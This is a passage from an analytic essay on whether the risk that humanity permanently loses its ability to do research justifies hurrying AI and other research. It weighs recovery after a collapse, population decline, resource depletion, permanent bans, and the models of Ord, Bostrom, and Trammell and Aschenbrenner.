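That last point explains why Dartnell's statements seem to conflict. *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) concludes that the task would be difficult. This conclusion disappointed the philosopher William MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* (2022) cites preserving coal for a possible recovery as one reason to give up fossil fuels quickly. Dartnell later explained that he had assumed the coal was gone, as it might be if the collapse came one or two hundred years from now, or if the survivors lived too far from a mine. The essay is therefore about a harder case than a collapse today.

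Early mechanization would be difficult without cheap coal. The first steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and Dartnell wondered whether anyone could test such machines where fuel was scarce. He also doubted that a society could build internal combustion engines without first learning on simpler ones. But survivors, unlike the original inventors, could dismantle a good engine and copy it.

Water and wind could supply much of the mechanical power and electricity. Both drove mills for centuries before anyone understood electromagnetism, and a generator needs little more than magnets and copper wire. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill obtained over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. But Rodriguez estimates that an average American's way of life takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year and a European's 40,000, so a windmill for every household would not restore modern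 consumption. Solar panels would have to come later, because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, but mirrors that focus sunlight on a boiler are much easier to make.

Industrial heat is the harder problem, because smelting iron and making cement take very high temperatures over large volumes, which solar mirrors struggle to provide. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* explains that electricity is awkward too, because anything hot enough to melt large amounts of material tends to damage the heater, whereas fuel is consumed anyway. Dartnell concluded that there are "few good options but to burn stuff". Electricity can do more than this suggests, because steelmakers already melt scrap with electric arcs and replace the carbon electrodes as they wear away. A settlement with power from a dam and scrap from a ruined city might eventually do the same, but it would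 need a good deal of industry first.

Charcoal can replace much of the missing coal. It burns hotter than coal, and Brazil still uses it to make a large share of its steel. After a great loss of population, forests would spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two, but land would still limit the supply of charcoal. As a rough calculation, suppose that a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, and that a tonne of wood gives two-thirds as much heat as a tonne of coal. Matching the 50 million tonnes or so of coal that Britain mined in 1850 would take about 15 million hectares, or roughly two-thirds of Great Britain. Turning the wood into charcoal loses at least half of its energy, so matching that coal with charcoal would take more land than all of Great Britain.

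A charcoal economy would therefore stay small, and as its population grew it would face the same wood shortage that raised prices in Elizabethan England. But the first decades of industrialization needed much less fuel than Britain burned in 1850, and a small industry is enough to build dams and turbines. Expensive fuel would slow recovery, perhaps by centuries, but I know of no convincing argument that it would prevent recovery while surface coal, forests and rivers remain.

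### Metals in the ruins

Ores are a weaker part of Hoyle's case, because using a metal does not destroy it. Readers of *Why safety is not safe* disagreed about how easily the used metal could be recovered. One argued that the wreckage of an industrial civilization "would make better ore than any natural stratum". Another replied that civilization scatters its minerals and wears them down, so that recovering them takes more energy than mining them did, and asked why nobody mines landfills now if they are such good ore.

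Each of them is right about some metals. A steel-framed building or a railway line is a large, pure, visible deposit, and companies already recycle such things. Even thoroughly rusted steel is iron oxide, which miners dig up as ore, so Dartnell thinks smiths could use seventeenth-century methods to work the remains of a Manhattan skyscraper a thousand years later. Copper cable and aluminium sheet are also easy to reuse. Scrap aluminium is especially useful because a simple furnace can melt it, whereas extracting the metal from ore takes huge amounts of electricity. The objection about scattering applies to rarer elements that manufacturers use in tiny quantities, such as those in electronics. A reader of Jehn's review who also thought ruins would be a good source of metal recommended Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) for a longer discussion.

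Survivors would also regain skills if they could work metal. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Some salvaged parts would save generations of effort. Engineers took two or three hundred years to develop an accurate metal screw thread, but a survivor who found a long, accurate screw in an old lathe could use it to cut others.

Sulfur is a better example of what Brown feared. People have already mined most of the sulfur in easily reached volcanic deposits, and sulfuric acid is essential for fertilizer, batteries and explosives. Survivors could get sulfur from pyrite, a common mineral, but that takes more knowledge of chemistry. In this case depletion raises the amount of knowledge a society needs to start. Brown accounted for this but largely ignored the additional knowledge that a later society would inherit.

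### Institutions and research

Materials and manuals are of little use to people who cannot trade safely or keep what they build. Dartnell drafted a ten-step guide to setting up a democracy for *The Knowledge* but discarded it because he thought whoever had the biggest gun would decide. Rodriguez is more hopeful because many laws, religions and political ideas have outlasted the states that produced them. She expects property rights and the scientific method to survive in some places, and one such place would be enough because others could copy it.

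The same reasoning makes a permanent rejection of technology unlikely. Survivors of a technological disaster might well reject machines, and Jehn notes that they could treat the ruins as a warning. But for the rejection to last, every group would have to keep rejecting technology for thousands of years, even though any group that changed its mind would gain better tools and weapons. Enforcing a worldwide ban would itself require advanced technology.

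Research would then depend on farmers growing enough food to support the researchers. One reader of *Why safety is not safe* proposed taxing everyone 10% so that a tenth of the population could do science. Another objected that subsistence farmers might not be able to spare that much, and the first replied that even 2% would support many people. If one worker can feed five others, as Rodriguez estimates, farmers could spare far more than 10%.

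How far a civilization must recover before it can resume research depends on the kind of research. Some work on human enhancement could resume fairly early, because useful drugs do not require computer chips. Advanced AI would be among the last technologies to return, because it needs the purest materials and the longest supply chains. Most people would consider a world with railways, antibiotics and electric light to have recovered, but it might still be generations away from building a computer.

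### One industrial revolution

Farming began independently many times, but industrialization did so only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and historians disagree about why. Some think that a growing market was enough to start it and that earlier societies were unlucky. The Roman Empire had extensive trade, property rights and rising coal production. China under the Northern Song dynasty, between 960 and 1127, had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Others believe that neither Rome nor China was close to industrializing, because Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention.

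The fact that industrialization began independently only once is weak evidence that it is unlikely. Farming could begin independently several times because the societies that invented it were isolated from one another. By the eighteenth century, ships carried goods and ideas around the world, and Britain's methods spread before any other society had time to industrialize independently. History would probably contain only one case even if industrialization were easy, just as it would if Britain had been extraordinarily lucky.

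Past collapses are also an imperfect guide to a sudden one. Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, describes most of them as slow. Grist quotes Kemp as saying that a peasant in Spain might barely have noticed the fall of Rome. Farm technology even improved afterwards, with better ploughs, harnesses and water wheels. These cases show that useful knowledge can survive the end of a state, but they don't show what would happen in a sudden worldwide breakdown among people who mostly have never grown their own food.

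Jehn also describes a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues, which used radiocarbon dates to follow prehistoric populations over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered frequent declines recovered faster from new ones. This is a warning for modern societies, which have had little experience of such declines.

### Estimates of the odds

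Jehn estimates that recovery would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years from foraging to established farming, another 2,500 or so from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state (based on a study of 23 regional histories), and 500 for industrialization. China cut the share of its workforce in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in only fifty years, but it could learn from countries that had already industrialized. All these figures are durations of successful transitions under good conditions, so they don't show how likely recovery is. Jehn expects a return to pre-industrial life in a few thousand years but is much less sure that industrialization would follow.

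Rodriguez tried to calculate that probability by treating industrialization as an event that happens at random, at a constant average rate, once people are farming. Her best guess for the average wait is 10,000 years. Her pessimistic estimate of 90,000 years assumes Britain was so lucky that industrialization would have happened by now in only one of ten possible histories.

She then shortened both waits to allow for what survivors would inherit. Her factors are 0.5 to 1.5 for natural resources and leftover equipment, 1.1 to 2 for knowledge, 1.1 to 3 for population growth, 5 to 10 for institutions and values, and 0.9 to 1 for hostility to technology. Multiplying them gives a speed-up of roughly 3 to 90 times, and recovery in 100 to 3,700 years on the best guess or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. The factor for institutions is by far the largest, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative.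 Without it, the speed-up would be about 0.5 to 9 times, so recovery might take twice as long as the original process.

The last step compares recovery with natural extinction. If recovery comes at random after an average of *T* years, and extinction comes at random at a rate of μ a year, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + μ*T*).

Rodriguez's published figures fit this formula. For μ she used the upper limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. With the limit of 1 in 870,000, an average wait of 30,000 years gives a 97% chance of recovery, and the shortest waits give 99.99%. With the limit of 1 in 14,000, the same 30,000-year wait gives only 32%. The 32% figure deserves little weight because it assumes a rate that is almost certainly too high.

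The high figures have a more serious weakness. The formula assumes that people will industrialize eventually if they live long enough, which is exactly what Hoyle denied. To include his possibility, let *b* be the chance that some permanent obstacle prevents recovery. The chance of non-recovery is then

*r* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × μ*T* / (1 + μ*T*).

If the wait lasts Jehn's 5,000 years and the annual risk of natural extinction is at the limit of 1 in 870,000, natural extinction during the wait adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. Nearly all of the risk comes from *b*, for which there are no statistics.

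A 5 to 10% chance of never regaining advanced technology seems reasonable for a collapse this century that destroyed both industry and organized farming. The evidence on metals, books and surface coal counts against a much higher estimate. Recovery could still fail because of extreme warming or an unknown bottleneck, or because the first industrial revolution was very lucky, and Rodriguez's own loss of confidence is another reason not to go much lower. The chance should be smaller if some regions kept their farms and workshops, and larger if the collapse came after another two centuries of coal mining. Repeated collapses would raise it further. Rodriguez thinks the remaining resources could support one recovery or a few, but is much less confident about many.

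### From collapse to closure

An invented example shows how this affects the annual hazard. Suppose that a collapse deep enough to end industry has a 0.05% chance of happening each year, and that survivors would never recover from 10% of such collapses. The annual probability of permanent closure by this route is

0.0005 × 0.10 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. For people alive at the time, the relevant figure is the whole 1 in 2,000, since even a quick recovery would probably come too late for most of them. If survivors would fail to recover from only 1% of collapses, the risk of permanent closure falls to 1 in 200,000 a year and the risk to the living stays the same.

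The evidence on recovery also makes the high estimate of the hazard from nuclear war hard to defend. That estimate assumed that half of all wars killing a tenth of humanity would end research for good. The nuclear specialists' answers implied that about 7% of such wars would cause extinction. Even if all the others destroyed industry everywhere, a 10% chance of non-recovery would raise the share that end research for good to only about 16%. For that share to reach 50%, survivors would have to fail to recover nearly half the time, even though many of these wars would leave whole continents with working farms and universities. Using 16% instead lowers the high estimate for all sudden catastrophes from about 0.1% a year to about 0.05%, most of which is Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

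## Stagnation, population decline and prohibition

Research could end without a disaster if new ideas became too hard to find, too few people were left to look for them, essential materials ran out, or governments banned the work. Most of these processes would take decades to do serious damage, so people would have time to notice and respond. A ban could come much faster, but it would have to last for a very long time to close the window of opportunity.

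### The end of Zheng He's voyages

The main historical example in *Why safety is not safe* is the Chinese fleet that Admiral Zheng He took as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century. China's ocean-going ships were arguably still better than any Europe could build, but its great fleets had vanished by the sixteenth century. The post attributes this to a force that it says was far more damaging to Chinese progress than war, plague or famine.

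This overstates how much of China's seafaring stopped. The Ming court funded seven expeditions between 1405 and 1433, largely to display its power and bring foreign rulers into its tribute system. After the funding ended, Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia, often illegally before the court legalized much of their trade in 1567. The voyages were also closer to diplomacy than to research, so their end is weak evidence about how research ends.

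Historians disagree about the reasons. Some stress the cost of the fleets, some the Mongol threat in the north, and others the rivalry between the eunuchs who ran the voyages and the officials who resented them. The post suggests a deeper cause in China's political unity, which some writers attribute to flat terrain or irrigated rice farming, though others dispute this. These explanations are compatible. A court with other worries could cancel the fleet, and because it governed the whole country, no rival Chinese state could send another. Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to Spain after Portugal turned it down.

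The example shows that one government can end a program for everyone it rules, but not that the whole world can stop. Portuguese ships rounded the southern tip of Africa before the end of the century, and China is now one of the leading scientific powers. A similar decision could close the window everywhere only if one authority governed the world or all the capable states gave up together. Globalization makes countries more alike, as rwallace feared, but it has also spread the money and skills for advanced research to more of them.

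### Ideas that take more work to find

A worldwide slowdown could happen without anyone deciding on it. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found research productivity falling sharply almost everywhere they looked.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. For nearly half a century the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of highly skilled workers. By 2014 this "effective number of researchers" was 18 times its 1971 level. Since the growth rate had not changed, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor is 8 with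 their narrowest count of relevant spending and 26 with a broad one. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

These figures count ideas as percentage improvements, so they don't show that scientists now achieve very little. Doubling the transistors on a modern chip adds far more of them than doubling the number on a chip from 1971. Over the 43 years, the number per chip grew about three-million-fold while the effort grew 18-fold, so each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors as before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that it might be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Productivity in their sense could keep falling forever without research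 ending.

Growth would slow if the number of researchers stopped rising. If effort stayed level and productivity kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate of chip density would halve every ten years. The slowdown would probably be milder, though. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in this field fell so fast because effort rose so fast, and a smaller effort would use up the easier ideas more slowly.

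Other causes of the decline also work slowly. Inventors are older when they file their first patent and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute. *Ultimate resource peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, adds that researchers are ageing and that people have become less tolerant of risk. These changes make progress harder, but they don't imply a date after which it would be impossible.

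### What happens when the population shrinks

A falling population threatens growth more than a constant one does. Jones (2022) explains in *The End of Economic Growth?* that a constant population keeps producing ideas, and living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. If the population keeps shrinking, knowledge levels off.

In his simplest model, people come up with ideas as they work, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their number. Suppose it grows at a rate *g* at the start and the population then falls at a constant rate η. The growth rate of knowledge falls with it, and all the growth that will ever happen adds up to

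*g* / η.

If both rates are 1% a year, the total is 1, equal to a hundred years of growth at the original rate. People end up about 2.7 times as rich as they began (*e*¹), and living standards then stay level while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet". If ideas also get harder to find at the pace that he and his colleagues measured, final income is only 60 to 90% above the starting level, or about 45 to 65 years' worth of growth.

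Jones says knowledge would take between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, or about 250 years if ideas do not get harder to find. Those figures match his formula for a population that falls by 0.5% a year. If the population falls by 1% a year, the formula gives about 50 to 100 years.

Jones did find a deadline within this slow process. If governments supported larger families early enough, population and knowledge could both start growing again. But if they waited until technology was improving by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy in his model would lead to the Empty Planet, because extra people would then add too little to knowledge. By his equations, an economy that started with 2% growth and lost 0.5% of its people each year would take roughly two centuries to pass that point.

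The world's population has not begun to decline. The economist Dean Spears told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the world average is about 2.3 children per woman, down from around six in 1800. He cited United Nations projections that the average will reach two in 2064 and that the population will peak in 2084. The population peaks later because the large generations already born will still be having children. In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Michael Geruso expect a peak of about 10 billion followed by a steep fall, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Reason quotes their warning that without people to discover, invent and test things, "less creation will happen". They want the population to stabilize instead.

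### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson, who also proposed the Great Filter, expects trouble sooner. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he suggests in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that population may peak in about thirty years. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he forecasts several centuries of economic decline without innovation, starting in about forty years. A third post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, gives the mechanism. The world finds a roughly constant number of typical innovations each year, and each improves a small part of the economy by a certain percentage. If the economy shrinks to X% of its peak, it will produce innovations at no more than X% of the peak rate.

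Hanson concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt", but a reader of Overcoming Bias replied that the model implies only a fall to some unspecified percentage of its former level. If world fertility settled at 1.4, Hanson's figure for rich countries today, the population would shrink by about 30% in each 25-year generation and halve in about fifty years. A population of ten billion would then fall to five billion, about the level of the late 1980s. Research was still advancing then, although the same number of people would achieve less now that ideas are harder to find. Extinction would take far longer, 1,660 years at that fertility rate, according to a figure from Hanson quoted in Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023).

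A smaller population could also put a larger share of its people into research. SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* points out that an economy can produce more ideas by changing how it uses its workers. Only about one person in a thousand is a full-time researcher today, so a world with half as many people could keep the same number of researchers by doubling that share. The share could not keep rising indefinitely, and some of the extra recruits would be less talented, but raising it might delay the slowdown by several generations.

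Hanson's worry that a culture of innovation might be hard to restart long after it has been lost is harder to answer. But he expects the population to recover eventually, through the growth of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Their descendants might have little interest in advanced research, though it is hard to believe that none of them ever would. Hanson predicts a pause of several centuries, which would not close the window permanently.

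### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

Jones thinks AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising while the population falls. Hanson thinks the economy could go on growing if AI as capable as people became cheap before the decline went too far.

If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, better tools would have to raise the output of each by about 1% a year to make up for it. If ideas also kept getting harder to find at the American rate of 5% a year, the tools would have to raise output by about 6% a year. AI systems already write software and help to prove theorems. Whether they can run a whole research program without people is less settled, but a gradual loss of researchers would not make that necessary for many decades.

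AI may well arrive before the population peaks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers cases in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, becomes available after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. Even in the slowest case, AGI arrives nearly four decades before the UN's date for the peak. If this range is roughly right, falling birth rates are no reason to hurry AI. If machines turn out to be unable to do research, hurrying will not change that.

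Haste might matter if AI were possible but needed more research than a shrinking population could supply. On Jones's figures, the world would still make at least as much progress as 45 years at the starting rate would bring, so choosing the right projects would probably matter more than starting them a year earlier. Enhancement could also help, because, as Jones notes, the population could grow even with few births if medicine brought death rates close to zero.

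### Forecasts of depletion

In the 2009 thread, a reader who wanted AI quickly gave a different reason for hurrying. This reader extrapolated from present trends to a "horse-and-cart world", expected wars over the last of the oil, and thought the only hope of safe AI was to cobble some kind of AI together before "petrocollapse". Another reader asked several times for a date, and the most exact answer was "possibly within our lifetimes".

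Others answered that resources run out gradually, and that rising prices give people a reason to use less and look for substitutes. Engineers can also make liquid fuel from water and carbon dioxide if they have enough energy. A sociology student gave less than a 1% chance that scarcity would halve income per person in many wealthy countries within fifty years. Even if that happened, the student gave less than a 5% chance of a large nuclear war between major powers that understood the consequences.

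Seventeen years later, the student's forecast has been much more accurate so far. World oil production grew by roughly a fifth between 2009 and 2024. Output in the United States more than doubled as companies learned to extract oil from shale, and solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. The forecast runs until 2059, so it could still fail, and the reader who feared collapse was right that farming and industry depend heavily on fossil fuels. But anyone who had rushed AI to beat an oil collapse in the 2010s or early 2020s would have taken a risk to avoid something that did not happen.

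The most famous forecasts of this kind are in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study based on a computer model of the world economy. The book calculated that if consumption kept growing exponentially, known reserves would last about 20 years for oil and 21 for copper. With five times those reserves, oil would last 50 years and copper 48, so both would have run out by 2022. The world now produces more oil than it did in 1972 and about three times as much copper. These figures were illustrations of how fast exponential growth uses up resources rather than simple failed predictions, and consumption grew more slowly than the assumed rate. The book's main warning was that population and industrial growth would stop within a century, and that deadline has not passed.

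Resource depletion also wouldn't close the window just by making people poorer. One reader in the thread observed that laboratories need few materials compared with the rest of the economy. A government facing shortages could keep some research going for a long time if it chose to.

### How a temporary ban could become permanent

A ban could end research much sooner than any of these trends, though few people propose a permanent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, but Bostrom says they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. He worries that a pause meant to be short could become what he calls a "de facto permaban".

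He describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. People often care far more about what happens today than next week. Someone who has resolved to go swimming may stand by the cold water and keep putting it off by another minute. Similarly, the people in charge of launching AGI might sincerely plan to do it later, decide "not today" when the date arrived, and do the same at every later date.

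The same thing could happen even if nobody were inconsistent. Suppose the people who decide are always fairly healthy and not very old. They can expect to live for decades, so waiting for a safer system is in their interest. By the time they are old enough to want a launch, younger people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. A company's pause for extra precautions tends to end when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful, but other countries can carry on. A permanent halt becomes a serious possibility only under a tightly enforced global ban, because no one is left outside it to continue the work. Without such enforcement, development would move to secret programs or to the least cooperative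 states, which would be dangerous but would not close the window.

Suppose governments reconsidered a ban every ten years and had a 90% chance of renewing it each time. The ban would have about a 35% chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in 30,000 of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a 99.3% chance of renewal each time. This calculation treats every decision as independent, so it may understate how long a ban would last, because people who have grown up under a ban may find it natural and the officials who enforce it may gain power. But Bostrom notes that if hardware and algorithms kept improving, people might eventually be able to run dangerous systems on ordinary computers, which would make enforcement almost impossible.

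Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit, has long been widely banned. A European treaty has prohibited it since 1997. By 2020 about 75 countries forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress barred the drug regulator in 2015 from considering applications for trials of the technique, using a clause in an annual spending law, and then kept renewing the clause. Legislators could therefore keep the ban going without deciding that it should be permanent, much as Bostrom fears.

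Even so, these rules have not closed the window on this technology. No world authority enforces them, and the European treaty binds only the countries that ratified it. Many of the rules forbid pregnancies from edited embryos but let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His case shows that one determined team could break the ban. A ban on advanced AI would be easier to police at present, since the largest systems need enormous data centres, whereas an embryologist can work in a small clinic.

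### How much speed slow closure can justify

If the window will take many decades to close, that does not justify hurrying to finish research a few years sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that falling population will eventually end research for good, equally likely in any year between 2100 and 2300. The risk from this cause is zero until 2100 and about 0.1% a year after that. A project due in 2050 would gain nothing by finishing a year early. One due in 2120 would gain about as much by finishing a year early as it would on the highest estimate for sudden catastrophes, but people would have most of a century to raise birth rates or recruit more researchers instead.

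The danger of prohibition could come sooner. If the world had a 1% chance each year of adopting an enforced global ban, and one such ban in a hundred never ended, the annual risk of a permanent ban would be 0.01%, the same as the middle estimate for sudden catastrophes. Both numbers are guesses, and the share of bans that never end may be much too high. Hurrying research is a poor defence against a ban, since an accident in a rushed project is one of the likeliest things to provoke one. Writing an expiry date into the law would be safer, although the American clause on genome editing shows how easily renewal becomes routine.

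## Whether faster progress also brings catastrophe closer

Hurrying helps only if it speeds up research more than it brings the danger closer. Faster science would not change when an asteroid hits, but it would bring forward the invention of new weapons.

### Skipping a year or losing one

Toby Ord examined this problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organization Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts science, technology, the economy, institutions and moral norms a year ahead of where they would have been. If life generally improves over time, people at every later date are better off as a result. This is a standard economic case for faster progress.

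Ord replies that the case for faster progress ignores how humanity will end. If the end is exogenous, progress does not change its date. Advancing progress by a year then replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which could be much higher. If the end is endogenous, such as an invention that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery, advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer, so humanity loses a year and gains nothing in return.

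Suppose that the quality of life is 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, after which humanity ends. Advancing progress by one period gives these totals:

| Case | Quality in successive periods | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 55 |
| Progress advances, end stays fixed | 2, 3, 4 … 11 | 65 |
| Progress advances, end moves too | 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 54 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, faster progress replaces a period worth 1 with a period worth 11. If faster progress brings the end forward by the same amount, people reach every later level sooner but live through the same levels, minus the first. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better.

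Someone who doesn't know which kind of end to expect can still decide by weighing the odds. In the example, advancing progress gains 10 if the end is exogenous and loses 1 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an exogenous end is above one in eleven. Ord makes the same point by assuming that final years are ten times as good as present ones, which puts the required chance at 10%. He thinks this may be a promising way to rescue the case for progress. But the required chance depends heavily on the multiple, and rises to 50% if the final years are only twice as good.

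Ord thinks economists overlooked the problem because in their models progress usually continues forever, so there is always more future to bring forward. He argues that the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives cannot show whether it will also shorten humanity's future. He does not claim that faster progress is bad, or say which kind of end is more likely.

### Which dangers keep to the calendar

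Suppose a civilization could build a safe superintelligence once its technology reached level 80, but any small group could build a civilization-ending weapon at level 70. The weapon would come first at any speed, and if the two levels were reversed, the superintelligence would come first even with slow progress. The window argument therefore works only if at least some of the danger comes from causes that do not speed up along with the research.

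Ord's exogenous ends include the sun burning out, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. His endogenous ends are a build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, running out of resources too early, and human-made catastrophes such as nuclear war. Natural disasters account for very little of the annual hazard, so if the same classification applied to the window of opportunity, the argument for haste would lose nearly all its support.

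Nuclear war is the most important disputed case, because it makes up most of the middle estimate of the hazard. Ord counts it as endogenous because scientific progress made it possible. But the bombs already exist, and whether China invades Taiwan in a given year depends very little on how fast biologists or programmers work. Finishing their research a year earlier would avoid about a year of nuclear risk, unless the race to finish it made war more likely. People who hurry AI can't hurry international politics by the same amount. Ord's classification fits his own thought experiment better, because politics moves forward there too, and a crisis due in 2040 comes in 2039.

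Engineered pandemics fit Ord's sorting more closely. The danger grows as biotechnology gets cheaper, and much of the research behind human enhancement is biotechnology. Some of the danger already exists and accumulates each year, but someone who fears the window will close mainly because of engineered pandemics has a weak reason to hurry biological research.

It is harder to tell whether faster progress would bring on the slower causes sooner. Faster growth uses up ores and fuels sooner, but it also helps people find substitutes sooner. Population decline depends largely on how many children people choose to have, which has little to do with the pace of AI research, although prosperity may lower birth rates. A ban may follow an election or an accident in a hurried project. Nobody knows whether decadence grows with time or with wealth.

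### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to expect catastrophe to come from technological progress itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

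In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković quotes the hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, some new capability will eventually make a devastating catastrophe very likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have limited ability to prevent individuals and small groups from doing harm, and the world has limited ability to solve problems that need every country's cooperation. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

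Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could have made an atomic bomb with some glass, some metal and an electric current. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* describes how the destruction would continue until nobody could make any more bombs. If survivors rebuilt, they would still have the dangerous knowledge or their physicists would rediscover it. Surviving coal, metals and libraries would not remove this obstacle to recovery.

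Even if the hypothesis is true, a civilization might draw a black ball and still keep its window. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Research could probably recover from most events of that size.

The hypothesis involves two processes, invention and the improvement of institutions. Bostrom's general remedy is far stronger preventive policing and global governance, both of which would take a lot of political work. If faster research leaves fewer years for that work, it increases the danger. A defender of haste might answer that a well-behaved superintelligence could supply the missing governance. But it would have to arrive before the black ball, and going faster along a single path does not change the order of inventions.

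Ćirković, an astronomer, criticizes Bostrom's urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. Engineers develop a technology in steps they can explain, mostly from neighbouring technologies, so he thinks researchers could map what is possible and locate the black balls before anyone draws them. He points out that a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part of the car. He also finds the condition that "technological development continues" ambiguous, since a society might steer development instead of letting it run as it does now. He presents his policy proposals as additions to Bostrom's, but his objection to the urn implies that, if mapping works, a civilization should look for dangerous technologies before it speeds up research.

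It is uncertain whether mapping the black balls would work. Ćirković cites Orville Wright's statement that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris to show how unreliable claims of impossibility are, but experts who make such mistakes would leave some black balls off the map. Ćirković's objection to Bostrom's remedy of extreme surveillance is stronger. He points out that totalitarian rule can turn people into would-be destroyers of civilization, so the surveillance might enlarge the group it was supposed to control.

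### Objections to Ord's model

Nobody has a way to advance everything at once. Governments and companies speed up particular fields, and the rest of society may lag behind. Ord accepts this but says it may not help the advocates of progress, because if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some fields would be good, then advancing the remaining fields must be worse than advancing everything.

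His result also assumes that the skipped year would have been good. Someone who thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything valuable in human life today, and that further progress will end that suffering, might be glad to skip a year even if humanity ended a year sooner. Few advocates of progress would want to defend it on that basis.

Others doubt that standing still is possible, because a society that stops advancing may start to decline. Ord says his argument does not undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis, nor does it undermine the modest conclusion that humanity should not let research stop. But a need for some growth does not show that faster growth would be better. An economy that is safer growing at 2% than at zero might be more dangerous at 5%.

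The most serious objection is that many dangers are neither exogenous nor endogenous in Ord's sense. With a state risk, a civilization that skips a year in a vulnerable condition also skips that year's risk. Ord mentions this possibility in a note. Let *v* be the value of the skipped year, *h* the chance that a catastrophe would have struck during it, and *V* the value of everything afterwards if humanity survives. Living through the year gives *v* + (1 − *h*)*V*, while jumping over it gives *V*. The jump is better if

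*hV* > *v*.

If *h* is 1 in 10,000, the future has to be worth more than 10,000 years like the present one. Someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years would easily accept that. But the calculation assumes that the jump is safe, which the vulnerable world hypothesis puts in doubt.

### Passing through the dangerous levels sooner

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the strongest reply to Ord on this kind of risk. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through every level once. The total risk *X* is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Spending fifty years at levels with a hazard of 0.1% a year adds 0.05 to *X*, while passing through the same levels twice as fast adds only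 0.025.

Faster growth lowers the total risk, meaning the hazard added up over all time, whenever that total is finite. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the old speed, so a faster pace cannot make survival less likely. Stopping progress forever at any level of technology with some hazard also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world that keeps returning to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but the world would go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again and again.

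Pausing one dangerous technology differs from stagnation because safety research can continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development in which the systems already built remain dangerous but the hazard falls as researchers learn more about safety.

The simplest model gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* the share of possible consumption that society keeps, the hazard is

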